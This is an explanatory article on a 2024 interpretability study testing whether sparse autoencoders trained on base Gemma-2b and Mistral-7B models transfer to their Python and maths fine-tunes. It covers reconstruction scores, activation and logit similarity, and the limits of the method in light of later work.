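# Taras Kutsyk's feature-level test of whether sparse autoencoder features keep their meaning after fine-tuning

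## The question, the two model pairs and the overall scores

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* is a 2024 study in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internal state. A sparse autoencoder, one of the field's main tools, is a small second network that breaks a language model's internal state into many components, called features. Researchers can often name what a feature responds to. An SAE is expensive to train and fits one particular model. Taras Kutsyk, Tommaso Mencattini and Ciprian Florea wanted to know whether it still works after that model undergoes further training.

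Kutsyk took sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on two base models, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, and ran them unchanged on fine-tuned versions of those models, one for writing Python code and one for mathematics. Kutsyk then compared individual features across each pair by measuring when they fired and which next words they favoured, but did not read the text that activated them in the fine-tuned model. The statements about a feature's meaning are therefore inferences from those measurements.

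The study began as a project for AI Safety Fundamentals, a course from BlueDot Impact. It appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum, on 29 September 2024, according to the forum's topic page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*. Kutsyk is a master's student at the University of L'Aquila and a winter 2024 scholar at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, according to Kutsyk's profile on the forum. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cited the post under all three names within months. The team also presented a paper version at the UniReps workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, according to a notice on Mencattini's website, *Sae Transfer Neurips*.

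### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. The individual numbers in this vector are hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more properties than the vector has dimensions by giving each property its own direction. It can do this because few properties are present at any one token. Kutsyk and colleagues give the example of "this line is inside a for-loop in Python", a property that is of no use in a poem.

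An SAE tries to undo the mixing. It takes the vector x and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)ᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the non-negative activation of feature i, dᵢ is the direction that the feature contributes, and b is a fixed offset. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training adjusts the SAE's weights to bring the sum close to x, while a penalty on the total activation pushes most of the fᵢ(x) to zero. Researchers hope that the few features still active on each token correspond to properties the model uses, but training doesn't guarantee that a person can make sense of them.

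Each feature thus has two directions, and the difference between them matters for every measurement in the test. To detect a feature, the SAE projects x onto the encoder direction, which is the feature's row of W_enc, and adds a bias. The feature fires if the result is above zero. The SAE then uses the decoder direction, dᵢ, to add the feature to the reconstruction. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also distinguishes "encoding/detection" from "decoding/representation" directions.

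Suppose a feature has a bias of −3. If a token's vector projects onto the encoder direction at 5, the feature's activation is 2, and the SAE adds 2dᵢ to its reconstruction. If fine-tuning rotates the model's vectors slightly, so that the same token projects at 2.5, the feature no longer activates. The model may still hold the same information along a slightly different direction that the old encoder doesn't pick up. The feature may also still activate on the token when the decoder direction dᵢ is no longer the right one to add. A feature's activation pattern is therefore evidence about its encoder direction but not its decoder direction.

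### Why fine-tuning matters, and what was already known

Much of the interest in SAEs comes from AI safety. If features are the right units, researchers could use them to trace how a model gets from input to output, and perhaps show that some unwanted behaviour plays no part in a given computation. That work is slow and specific to one model. There are few strong base models, but Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had reached a million models by the time of the post, and fine-tuning costs much less than pretraining. Earlier work had shown that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's alignment, its trained tendency to behave as its developers intend. Kutsyk and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning breaks interpretability just as easily. If it didn't, they reasoned, interpreting a model's internals might be a better route to safety than relying on further training to keep the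 model aligned.

In a direct predecessor to this work, in July 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained separate SAEs on base models and on their chat versions, then swapped them. On Mistral-7B and the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base SAE did nearly as well on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE. It failed on a small set of tokens with unusually long activation vectors, mostly the marker that opens a text and, in the Mistral models, newlines. These made up less than 1% of tokens, but their errors were large enough to distort the averages, so the team filtered them out. With the first version of Gemma 2B, the base SAE did not work on the chat model at all. Tom Lieberum found that the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions differ far more than is normal for such a pair.

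The problem therefore lies in the model pair, not the SAE, though it is still unclear why Google's two versions are so far apart. The next generation does not have this problem. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that, on Gemma 2 2B, replacing the real activations with a base SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by almost the same amount for the base model (0.8631) and the chat model (0.8860).

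Kissane and colleagues also showed that a little extra training can repair a failing SAE. After five million more tokens of training on the Mistral chat model, the base SAE was about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million. Kutsyk and colleagues left this step out on purpose, because they wanted to see what transfers "by default". *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) also keeps its SAEs frozen, so that any change in the features' output must come from the language model and not from the SAE adapting. But freezing the SAE doesn't show whether it still describes the altered model properly.

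### The two pairs

The authors had little time and used SAEs that others had already published in SAELens, an open software library.

For Gemma-2b they used Joseph Bloom's SAE, which reads the residual stream at layer 6 (counting from zero) and has 16,384 features. The fine-tuned partner was Dishank Shah's Python-code model. Shah started from Gemma's instruct version, which was trained to follow instructions, so two rounds of further training separate his model from the base. For Mistral-7B they used Josh Engels's SAE at layer 8, which has 65,536 features. The partner was MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a model for mathematical problems fine-tuned directly from the base. In both cases fine-tuning could change every layer. If the layers below the SAE had been frozen, the SAE would have received identical activations in both models and "transferred" trivially.

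For each pair, they ran the same text, about 256,000 tokens from the SAE's training data, through both models and applied the same SAE to both, so only the language model varied. The scores therefore measure how the fine-tuned models handle the kind of text the base SAE was trained on, not the Python or mathematics that people use them for.

The Gemma pair is a poor test of what learning to code does to a model. It includes the step from base to instruct, where Kissane and colleagues had already seen SAEs fail, and there are no separate scores for the instruct model to show how much damage the Python training added. The two pairs also differ in model family, size, SAE and subject matter, so comparing them shows that transfer can go well or badly but can't isolate the reason.

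### The overall scores

The post's results, rounded in the first column to three decimals, were:

| Model | Cosine with base | L0 | Clean loss | Loss with SAE | Loss delta | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b (base) | – | 53.59 | 2.65 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2b Python | 0.669 | 84.74 | 3.29 | 7.50 | 4.21 | −10.27 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | – | 83.37 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
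| Mistral-7B MetaMath | 0.965 | 90.22 | 1.94 | 2.10 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

**Cosine with base** is the cosine of the angle between a token's residual-stream vectors in the base and fine-tuned models, averaged over all tokens. It does not involve the SAE. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, 0.965 corresponds to an angle of about 15 degrees, and 0.669 to about 48. The Mistral values cluster near 1, while the Gemma values are widely spread. In both pairs, the vector for the first token of a text is almost unchanged, and the similarity settles to its lower level within a few tokens.

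Kutsyk and coauthors computed this first to predict, with little compute, whether the SAE would transfer, and the prediction was right both times. They call it an unproven heuristic, which is fair given only two cases. In the comments, a former Google employee guessed that the two Gemma models might have been distilled separately, each trained to imitate a different larger model. The reply was that the Python model was an ordinary fine-tune of the instruct version, so any such gap should already exist between base and instruct. Nobody in the thread had evidence either way.

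**L0** is the average number of features that fire on a token. It rose by 58% for Gemma and by 8% for Mistral. By the paper's rule of thumb, a healthy SAE has fewer than 1% of its features active at once. All four models are well below that limit, including the Python model, whose 84.74 is about half a percent of 16,384 features. The SAE stayed sparse even on a model it could no longer describe, so sparsity alone would not have revealed the problem. Part of the rise in Gemma came from features that had never fired in the base model. The share of features that never fired fell from 48.1% in the base model to 0.1% in the Python model.

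**Loss delta** measures how much the SAE's errors worsen the model's predictions. It is the next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real vector at the SAE's layer, minus the loss of the unmodified model. The subtraction is necessary because both fine-tuned models were already somewhat worse than their base models on this text. Between the base and fine-tuned models, loss delta barely changed for Mistral, from 0.15 to 0.16, but rose from 0.51 to 4.21 for Gemma. If the losses are in natural-log units, as is usual, the reconstruction reduced the probability that the fine-tuned Gemma, the Python model, gave to the correct token by a factor of about 67 (geometric mean), compared with 1.7 for base Gemma.

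**Variance explained** is the coefficient of determination, R². It is one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared reconstruction error to the squared error of always predicting the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. The Python model's score of −10.27 therefore means that the SAE's squared error was 11.27 times that of predicting the mean. On base Gemma the ratio was 0.03.

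Rare high-norm tokens don't explain the −10.27. Like Kissane and colleagues' work, Kutsyk's test excluded activations with norms above a cut-off (290 for Gemma, 200 for Mistral) before computing the losses and variance explained. This removed 0.24% of the Gemma activations and 0.7% of the Mistral ones.

For Mistral, the post's text says that variance explained rose slightly after fine-tuning, but its table shows a fall from 0.68 to 0.58. The table must be right, since the next sentence of the text describes slightly worse reconstruction. Unexplained variance grew by nearly a third, from 0.32 to 0.42, but this did almost no extra harm to the model's predictions. The additional variance the SAE missed in MetaMath apparently mattered little for predicting this kind of text.

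Mistral's good result comes from a single layer, and depth may matter. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares base and instruct SAEs on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. The base SAE did about as well as the instruct model's own SAE at five of the six depths tested and did worse at the deepest.

### Why the authors did not stop there

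These scores indicate that the Mistral SAE transfers but the Gemma SAE does not. Kutsyk and colleagues considered the scores insufficient because people use SAEs to interpret a model through its features, and a reconstruction score doesn't measure whether a particular feature can still be used that way.

The score can overstate or understate how well features survive fine-tuning. Only about 90 of Mistral's 65,536 features fire on a typical token, so a rare feature could stop working without visibly changing the average. Conversely, if fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation, the reconstruction could be badly off on every token and the variance explained far below zero. But each encoder projection would shift only by a constant, so a feature would still rise and fall on much the same tokens, unless the shift carried it across its firing threshold. The authors did not test whether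 anything like this happened in Gemma.

Ideally, they would have taken an analysis of some computation in the base model, expressed in features, and checked whether it still held in the fine-tuned model. There was no standard way to do such an analysis, and they judged it out of scope for a blog post. Instead, they correlated each sampled feature with itself across the two models, once by its activations and once by its direct effect on the next-token scores. They call this a "(very) rough proxy" for the feature having the same function in both models.

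## Activation similarity: does a feature fire on the same text?

Activation similarity is the correlation between a feature's activations in the base model and its activations in the fine-tuned model, taken over the same tokens. For each feature, Kutsyk and colleagues had two lists of activations of equal length, both mostly zeros: a₁ to a_N for the base model and b₁ to b_N for the fine-tuned one. The similarity is

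r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(bₜ − b̄)²]

where ā and b̄ are the averages of the two lists. A score of 1 means that the activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated. (The post speaks only of a "correlation". This is Pearson's, the usual kind.)

### Where the measure comes from

The measure comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper. Its researchers investigated whether features are universal, meaning that the same ones form in different models. They took two one-layer transformers with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, and trained an SAE on each. Feature 12 in one SAE doesn't correspond to feature 12 in the other, so they needed a way to describe a feature that didn't depend on the model. They treated each feature as a function that assigns a value to each piece of data, and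 in practice represented that function as a list of activations over a fixed set of tokens.

For each feature in the first SAE, they searched the second for the feature with the most similar list. The median correlation of these best matches was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the same search over the transformers' neurons. Where a feature had no good match, they suggested that either the two SAEs had divided up a concept differently or the two models had learned different things.

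Kutsyk and colleagues used one SAE for both models, so they could compare each feature with itself instead of searching for a match. Their scores are easier to interpret because a fine-tuned model identical to its base would score exactly 1. The older method, which looks for the best match between two SAEs, can score well below 1 even when the language model is unchanged. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained two SAEs from different seeds on the same Qwen3 model and got a median best match of 0.77. The median was 0.44 between SAEs trained on different models of about a billion parameters. Mistral's 0.958, reported below, is therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.72.

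### The procedure

The team first measured each feature's density, the fraction of the 256,000 sampled tokens on which it fires. They used a separate measure for features that were dead in one of the two models, because a dead feature's activations are all zero and the correlation formula would divide by zero.

The team then sampled up to 1,000 "regular" features for each pair from the rest, meaning features with log densities between −5 and −1. The upper limit excludes features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, which are generally found hard to interpret. The post doesn't state whether a feature had to fall in this range in both models or only one. They computed each feature's activation similarity and plotted the scores as a histogram.

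A thousand features is about 1.5% of the Mistral SAE and about 12% of the roughly 8,500 Gemma features that fired in the base model. If the sampling was random, that is enough to estimate a share such as 10% to within about two percentage points. The weakness is that each feature's score may be based on very few tokens.

### The results

Mistral's regular features had a mean activation similarity of 0.958, and most scored between 0.9 and 1. Gemma's had a mean of 0.39, and their scores varied widely. About 10% scored above 0.8, so the rest must have averaged about 0.33.

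The team also compared each feature's density, meaning how often it fires, in the base and fine-tuned models. The correlation between the log densities was 0.94 for Mistral and 0.47 for Gemma. This is a weaker test than activation similarity, because a feature could fire on 500 tokens in each model with none in common. The Gemma figure may also depend on the small constant the team added to every density to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Nearly half of Gemma's features never fired in the base model, and if the calculation included them, the size of that constant would affect the result.

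In the density plots for base Gemma, most of the features that fired had log densities between −4 and −1. In the Python model, the range narrowed to between −3 and −1, with a sharp peak near −2.5, so many rare features had become common. Activation strength changed too. The logarithms of the non-zero activations form a single bell curve in base Gemma but three separate peaks in the Python model. The authors had no good explanation for the three peaks. Mistral kept its bell curve, with a similar mean and spread.

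For Mistral, the feature scores only confirm what the averages suggested. Gemma's high scores are the most interesting result in the study, because the averages did not predict them. Reconstruction fails on the Python model, yet about 100 of 1,000 sampled features appear to fire on much the same tokens as before. If that is right, an SAE that fails as a whole can contain features that still work, and discarding it because of its reconstruction score would lose them. The authors wrote that the result "could just as well be noise" and invited others to investigate it.

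Other work makes it plausible that some features survive fine-tuning. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared separate SAEs for Gemma's base and instruct versions at layer 12. They paired features by activation correlation and measured how well the two sets of decoder directions align after rotation. The score was 0.84, against 0.008 for random pairs, after a filter that kept about half the pairs. Much of the structure therefore survives the step from base to instruct, where base SAEs fail, but this doesn't show that the base SAE's encoder can still find it.

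### What a score can hide

An invented example shows what affects the correlation. Suppose a feature's activations on six tokens in the base model are (0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 5). It fires on the fourth token and more strongly on the sixth.

| Activations in the fine-tuned model | What changed | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 10) | Every value doubled | 1.00 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10) | The weaker context is gone | 0.83 |
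| (0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0) | The stronger context is gone | 0.38 |

Doubling every activation doesn't change the score. This is appropriate for comparing what a feature detects, but the doubling would matter to someone who flags text when the feature's activation passes a fixed threshold. In each of the other two rows, the feature stops firing in one of its two contexts, and the scores differ widely because large activations dominate the sum. A feature can pass the 0.8 mark after it stops firing in half of its original contexts, provided those are the ones where it fired more weakly.

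The correlation has to include zero activations. Ognev and colleagues keep them in the same kind of correlation because a token on which only one model's feature fires is a disagreement, and excluding that token would hide the disagreement.

If a sparse feature always fires at the same strength, and after fine-tuning it still fires on a fraction k of its original tokens and on no new ones, its activation similarity is about √k. Under these assumptions, a score of 0.8 corresponds to keeping 64% of the tokens, Mistral's mean of 0.958 to keeping 92%, and Gemma's mean of 0.39 to keeping 15%.

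New firings also lower the score. A feature that still fires on all its old tokens but fires g times as often overall scores about 1/√g. A Gemma feature whose log density rose from −4 to −2.5 fires about 32 times as often, so it would score only 0.18 even if it still fired on every old token. Some of Gemma's low scores may come from features like this.

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, describe a case that looks similar. They trained a one-layer model on English and Python, fine-tuned it on Lua, and trained a separate SAE on each version. The best match in the Lua model for a Python exception-handling feature had a correlation of 0.41. This match still responded to exceptions but was seven times more active on other tokens. They counted the original feature as lost, but counted a variable-assignment feature with a mean correlation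 of 0.85 across their models as kept.

They chose their cut-off of 0.8 after several rounds of inspecting features by hand, which lends some support to the same figure in Kutsyk's post, where Kutsyk doesn't explain the choice. The figure is still a convention, though. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) counts two features as matched at 0.7 or above, and by that standard Gemma's share of surviving features would be the same or larger.

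### Could the Gemma result be noise?

Two unrelated sparse features almost never fire on the same tokens, so their correlation is close to zero. Ognev and colleagues checked this by pairing features at random with others of similar frequency, a hundred times, and got correlations of about 0. Coincidence therefore can't explain why the high-scoring Gemma features fire together in both models. It is unclear whether the content of the text explains it, and whether the scores would hold up on other text.

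Some scores may be based on very few tokens. The table gives the expected number of firings at each density for Kutsyk's sample and for the three million tokens that Horn and Elliott used.

| Log density | Firings in 256,000 tokens | Firings in 3 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2.6 | 30 |
| −4 | 26 | 300 |
| −3 | 256 | 3,000 |
| −2 | 2,560 | 30,000 |
| −1 | 25,600 | 300,000 |

A feature can qualify as regular with as few as three firings. Suppose their strengths in the base model are 1, 1 and 8, and only the strongest remains after fine-tuning. The score is still 0.98, but it depends on one token. Even 26 firings may all come from a single document on an unusual subject. The extreme cases are probably a minority, since most of base Gemma's active features had log densities above −4, but the post doesn't give the densities of the features that scored above 0.8.

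*SharedSAE* shows how much a larger sample can change such results. Ognev and colleagues counted the models, out of four, in which each feature fired on at least 0.1% of tokens, and grouped the features by that count. When they enlarged the sample from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, 92% of the features in the four-model group stayed there, but only 22% of those in the one-model group did. If activation similarity behaves the same way, Gemma's high scores are more trustworthy than its low ones.

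A second possible cause is the marker that opens each text. The team filtered high-norm tokens out of the reconstruction scores but kept them for activation similarity. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that every such token in the first Gemma 2B was an opening marker. Kutsyk's filter removed about 600 tokens for Gemma. Since the vector at the start of a text barely differs between the two models, a feature that fires there in one will probably fire there in the other.

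A few hundred strong activations are enough to determine the score. For example, a feature might fire at strength 50 on the same 600 opening markers in both models. It might also fire at strength 2 on 2,000 ordinary tokens in the base model and on 2,000 different ones in the fine-tuned model. Its activation similarity would be above 0.99, even though none of the ordinary tokens it fires on are the same.

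Lan and colleagues had a related problem with some feature pairs, which fired mainly on end-of-text and padding tokens, spaces, line breaks or punctuation. These pairs greatly lowered the similarity between decoder directions, so the team removed them. Features can evidently correlate on such tokens without corresponding in any other way. It is hard to estimate how many of Gemma's high scores have this cause, because nobody has published which features have those scores.

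Recomputing the scores without these tokens would fix this. Dropping the first token of each text should be enough for Gemma but not for Mistral, where Kissane and colleagues found that more than a third of the outliers were line breaks and paragraph symbols. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the right filter depends on the model. In the middle layers of many models, most of the variation in the activations lies along a single direction because of extreme values at a few positions. Leaving out the first position cut that direction's share of the variation from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

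The result may also reflect a general resemblance between the two Gemma models, whose vectors for the same token still point in broadly similar directions. Part of that similarity may be a constant offset, which doesn't affect a correlation, but the rest would make the two models' projections onto almost any direction rise and fall together to some extent. To measure this effect, one could score a few thousand random directions in the same way, giving each a threshold so that it fires as often as a real feature. If 10% of them also scored above 0.8, the general resemblance would account for the result, which would then not be evidence about the SAE's features.

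Two further checks would address the small samples. Scoring a second set of 256,000 tokens would show whether the same features exceed 0.8 again, and breaking the scores down by density would show whether the high ones cluster among features that fired only a few times. Requiring a minimum number of firings would also help. Ognev and colleagues require ten, which would raise the lower limit in Kutsyk's sample from −5 to about −4.4.

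Kutsyk and colleagues report none of these checks. They have published their code, and every check would use the same SAE and the same two models without new training.

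## Changed, lost or new: what a single autoencoder cannot tell apart

Activation similarity measures only what a feature detects. Kutsyk and colleagues therefore also computed logit similarity, which compares a feature's direct effect on the next-token scores in the two models. Regular features averaged 0.952 for Gemma and 0.9996 for Mistral. They first concluded that the Gemma features that still fire on the same text also keep their downstream effect. They soon realised that the score shows almost nothing about the features and added a correction to the post.

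### Logit similarity

A language model produces its next-token scores, called logits, by multiplying its final residual-stream vector by an output matrix, the unembedding W_U. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the same matrix gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. That number is how far the feature would push the token's score up or down if no later layer interfered. Logit similarity is the correlation between two such lists:

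base model: W_U dᵢ

fine-tuned model: W′_U dᵢ

Both lines contain the same dᵢ, because both come from the same SAE, so only the output matrix differs. If fine-tuning had scrambled every layer but left that matrix unchanged, every feature would still have scored exactly 1. The team skipped dead features here, since the effect of a feature doesn't matter if it never fires. Including them would have exposed the problem, because they would probably have scored about as high as the live ones.

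The original measure did not have this flaw. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* compared features from two separately trained dictionaries, so the decoder directions could differ and the score could be low, as it often was. A feature for Arabic script had an activation similarity of 0.91 with its counterpart but a logit similarity of only 0.23. Another pair, which fires on the abbreviation "pone" in journal citations, had an activation similarity of 0.98 but a negative logit similarity, even though both features strongly promote the full stop that comes next. The rest of the vocabulary adds only noise to the correlation. Anthropic's model also had a single layer, so a feature's direct effect on the logits was a fair approximation of its whole effect. In Gemma, most of the 18 layers come after the SAE, and a feature can act through any of those later layers.

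In the correction, the authors attribute the high scores to an unembedding matrix that barely changed. They cite a Frobenius norm ratio of 1.117 for the Gemma pair, which is weak evidence because the norm measures only a matrix's overall size, and unrelated matrices can have the same size. The high correlations are better evidence. A feature's direct effect stays the same only if the fine-tuned model still writes the property along dᵢ, and the authors admit that "we never checked this premise!" High activation similarity doesn't establish the premise, because it concerns only the encoder direction. The authors thought it impossible to tell which features had kept their decoder direction when reconstruction was as poor as Gemma's.

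A regression could help tell these cases apart. It would hold the base SAE's activations on the fine-tuned model fixed and solve for the directions that best reconstruct the model's vectors from those activations. For a feature that still fires on the right text, the angle between the old and refitted directions would estimate how far it had moved. Rare features would need far more than 256,000 tokens, because a few firings can't determine a feature's direction when the regression is also fitting thousands of others.

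### Dead features that start to fire

The share of Gemma's features that were dead, meaning they never fired, fell from 48.1% (about 7,900) in the base model to 0.1% (about 16) in the Python model. Mistral's share barely changed, from 0.76% to 0.64%.

Features that fire only after fine-tuning don't show that Gemma gained thousands of new concepts. Kutsyk and colleagues explain that SAE training penalises activation, so an unused feature ends up pointing where none of the model's vectors reach. If it fires after fine-tuning, the vectors have moved into a region the SAE wasn't trained to describe. The feature detected nothing in the base model, so its firing later doesn't identify a concept.

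For a sample of up to 100 features that were dead in one model but not the other, the team replaced the correlation with what they call the activation error. This is the average absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the two activations, with 10⁻¹⁰ standing in for zero:

E = (1/N) Σ |log₁₀ aₜ − log₁₀ bₜ|

A zero activation therefore counts as −10. Where the feature is silent in both models, the difference is 0. Where it fires in one of them at strength a, the difference is 10 + log₁₀ a. If it fires on a share p of all tokens, with a typical strength a, then

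E ≈ p(10 + log₁₀ a)

The post does not break the measure down like this, but the result follows from the definition and changes how its numbers should be read. Activation error mostly measures how often a feature fires. Doubling p doubles the error, while strength has little effect, since increasing a from 0.01 to 1 raises the bracket only from 8 to 10. The last two columns below convert the reported errors, assuming a typical strength of 1.

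| Features | Activation error | Share of tokens | Tokens out of 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead in base Gemma only (mean) | 0.025 | 0.25% | 640 |
| Dead in base Mistral only (mean) | 0.0003 | 0.003% | 8 |
| Dead in Gemma Python only, first feature | 0.34 | 3.4% | 8,700 |
| Dead in Gemma Python only, second feature | 3.19 | 32% | 82,000 |

If the sampled Gemma features are typical, the 7,900 revived features together add about 20 active features per token, which is roughly two thirds of Gemma's rise in L0.

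The authors concluded that the revived features fire only "(very) slightly". For Gemma, the support for this comes from the largest activation among the 100 sampled features, which was 1.1, and not from the small error. The post doesn't give the typical strength of a live feature for comparison. For Mistral, they report no maximum and infer weak firing from the error alone. This doesn't follow, because a feature that fired at strength 50 on only seven tokens would also have an error of about 0.0003.

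They made the same inference about features that went silent in MetaMath. The error there was even smaller, so they concluded that the original activations had been very low, in a range where features are often uninterpretable, and expected little harm. We can tell from the numbers that these features were rare, but not whether they were weak. Losing them would hardly affect the average reconstruction, but a rare feature could be the one a safety researcher wants to monitor.

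The authors also expected that a little more SAE training would easily adjust the revived features. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* demonstrated such a repair on Mistral, where the base SAE already worked fairly well. It is an open question whether the repair would work on Gemma, where the failure was far worse.

The two Gemma features that stopped firing are more striking than the post suggests, because one of them fired on roughly a third of all tokens in the base model and on none in the Python model. A feature that common may not correspond to any clear concept, and a constant shift in the residual stream could have pushed it below its threshold on every token. The Python model might equally have stopped computing whatever the feature detected.

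### A direction rotated by 60 degrees

A commenter on the post liked the idea of using features that die after fine-tuning as a sign of what the model can no longer recognise. Kutsyk replied that the set-up was too limited for that. When a base feature stops activating, the model may have lost the property the feature detected, or it may now represent it along a different direction. Kutsyk saw no way to tell which had happened with only one SAE.

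A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a feature's encoder direction is (1, 0) and its bias is −3. In the base model, tokens with the property the feature detects have the vector (6, 0), so the feature has an activation of 6 − 3 = 3. The last column gives the activation of a second detector with the same bias but a direction rotated by 60 degrees.

| Model | Vector | Projection on the old direction | Old feature | Turned detector |
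|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (6, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, property rotated by 60° | (3, 5.2) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned, property removed | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The old feature gives zero in both fine-tuned models, although one of them holds the property at full strength. An old property can also look new in the same way. A different property that the base model stores at (0, 6) doesn't activate the feature, but if fine-tuning rotates it to (5.2, 3), the feature starts firing at 2.2.

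The same ambiguity affects later work with frozen SAEs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* treats any change in the SAE's output as "a genuine representational shift" and then identifies the features that fine-tuning disrupted. The shift is real in both fine-tuned rows of the table, so it doesn't show which row a "disrupted" feature belongs to.

Some evidence suggests that rotation alone can make an SAE fail. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post that accompanies the paper *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), compares an early and a final checkpoint from one training run of Pythia-70m, a small language model. An SAE that explained 0.907 of the variance at its own checkpoint scored −0.86 at the other. After a single fitted rotation of the vectors, it scored 0.73. The post calls this its most dubious result because it covers one layer of one model at one pair of checkpoints.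 Still, it shows that a score far below zero doesn't necessarily mean the features are gone.

The same fit would be easy to try on Gemma. One could use half of the text to find the rotation that best maps the Python model's vectors onto the base model's, then run the base SAE on the rotated vectors from the other half. If a silent feature fired again on its old tokens, it probably moved along with everything else. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* uses a more flexible map, a matrix plus a constant offset, to carry SAE weights between models of different sizes. Such a map would also correct a constant shift, but it might reconstruct a property from other information in the vector even if the model no longer represents that property separately. A rotation is less able to do that, but it can't undo a change in direction that affects only one feature.

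Another suggestion in the comments was to train a one-layer model to predict a feature's activations from the residual stream, and to use its accuracy to judge whether a language model "has" the feature. Kutsyk worried that the base SAE's activations on the fine-tuned model would be too noisy to learn from. But both language models can be run on the same text, so the predictor could avoid this problem by learning to predict the feature's activations on the base model from the fine-tuned model's residual stream vectors. In the table's example, it would find the turned direction.

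### A second autoencoder

Kutsyk's remedy was to train a separate SAE on each model and match their features by activation similarity. A feature's firing pattern doesn't depend on how the model orients its vectors, so this method could still match a feature that had been rotated. A feature from the fine-tuned model with no match in the base model would be new, assuming the base SAE had recovered every feature the base model represents, which Kutsyk called "a pretty strong assumption".

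Lan and colleagues ran the closest test on these models. They compared separate SAEs for the first Gemma 2B and its instruct version, which scored 0.84. Their measure, SVCCA, reduces each set of decoder directions to its main components and finds the combinations that correlate best across the two sets. Rotating one whole set doesn't change the score, so the result is consistent with instruction tuning having rotated much of Gemma's structure. That would explain why a base SAE fails on the instruct model.

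The 0.84 score is weaker evidence than it appears. It covers only the half of the pairs that passed the filters, and a pair needed an activation correlation of just 0.1 to qualify. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features within each set, gave 0.25. The Gemma comparison also had no control for the randomness of SAE training. When the team trained two SAEs from different seeds on the same Pythia-70m model, the average SVCCA at matching layers was only 0.376, although those SAEs were trained on little data.

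That randomness is the main problem for Kutsyk's proposal. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared.

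Here the language model hadn't changed. Under the same matching rule, someone who treated one SAE as "before fine-tuning" and the other as "after" would report that 70% of the features had disappeared and an equal number of new ones had appeared.

Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One, in an SAE for the smaller Pythia 160M, responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest available partner in the other SAE fires on fragments inside longer words. Comparing more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a given Pythia SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

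Agreement depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applied a similar matching test to an SAE with only 15 features and found far more agreement, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* shows that agreement falls as the dictionary grows.

| Number of features | Shared or matched across seeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93.3% | *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* |
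| 512 | 91.8% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 32,768 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M |
| about 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B |

The rows come from different models and slightly different matching rules, so only the broad trend is reliable. Kutsyk's SAEs, with 16,384 and 65,536 features, are of a size where the seed could matter. The type of SAE matters too, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on total activation, the kind Kutsyk's post describes, agree more across seeds than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active.

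These studies match features by their weights. Kutsyk proposed matching them by activation, but that has the same problem. Ognev and colleagues compared two SAEs on one Qwen3 model and found that the median feature's best match had an activation correlation of 0.77. With a cut-off of 0.8, more than half of those features would have counted as lost, even though the model had not changed.

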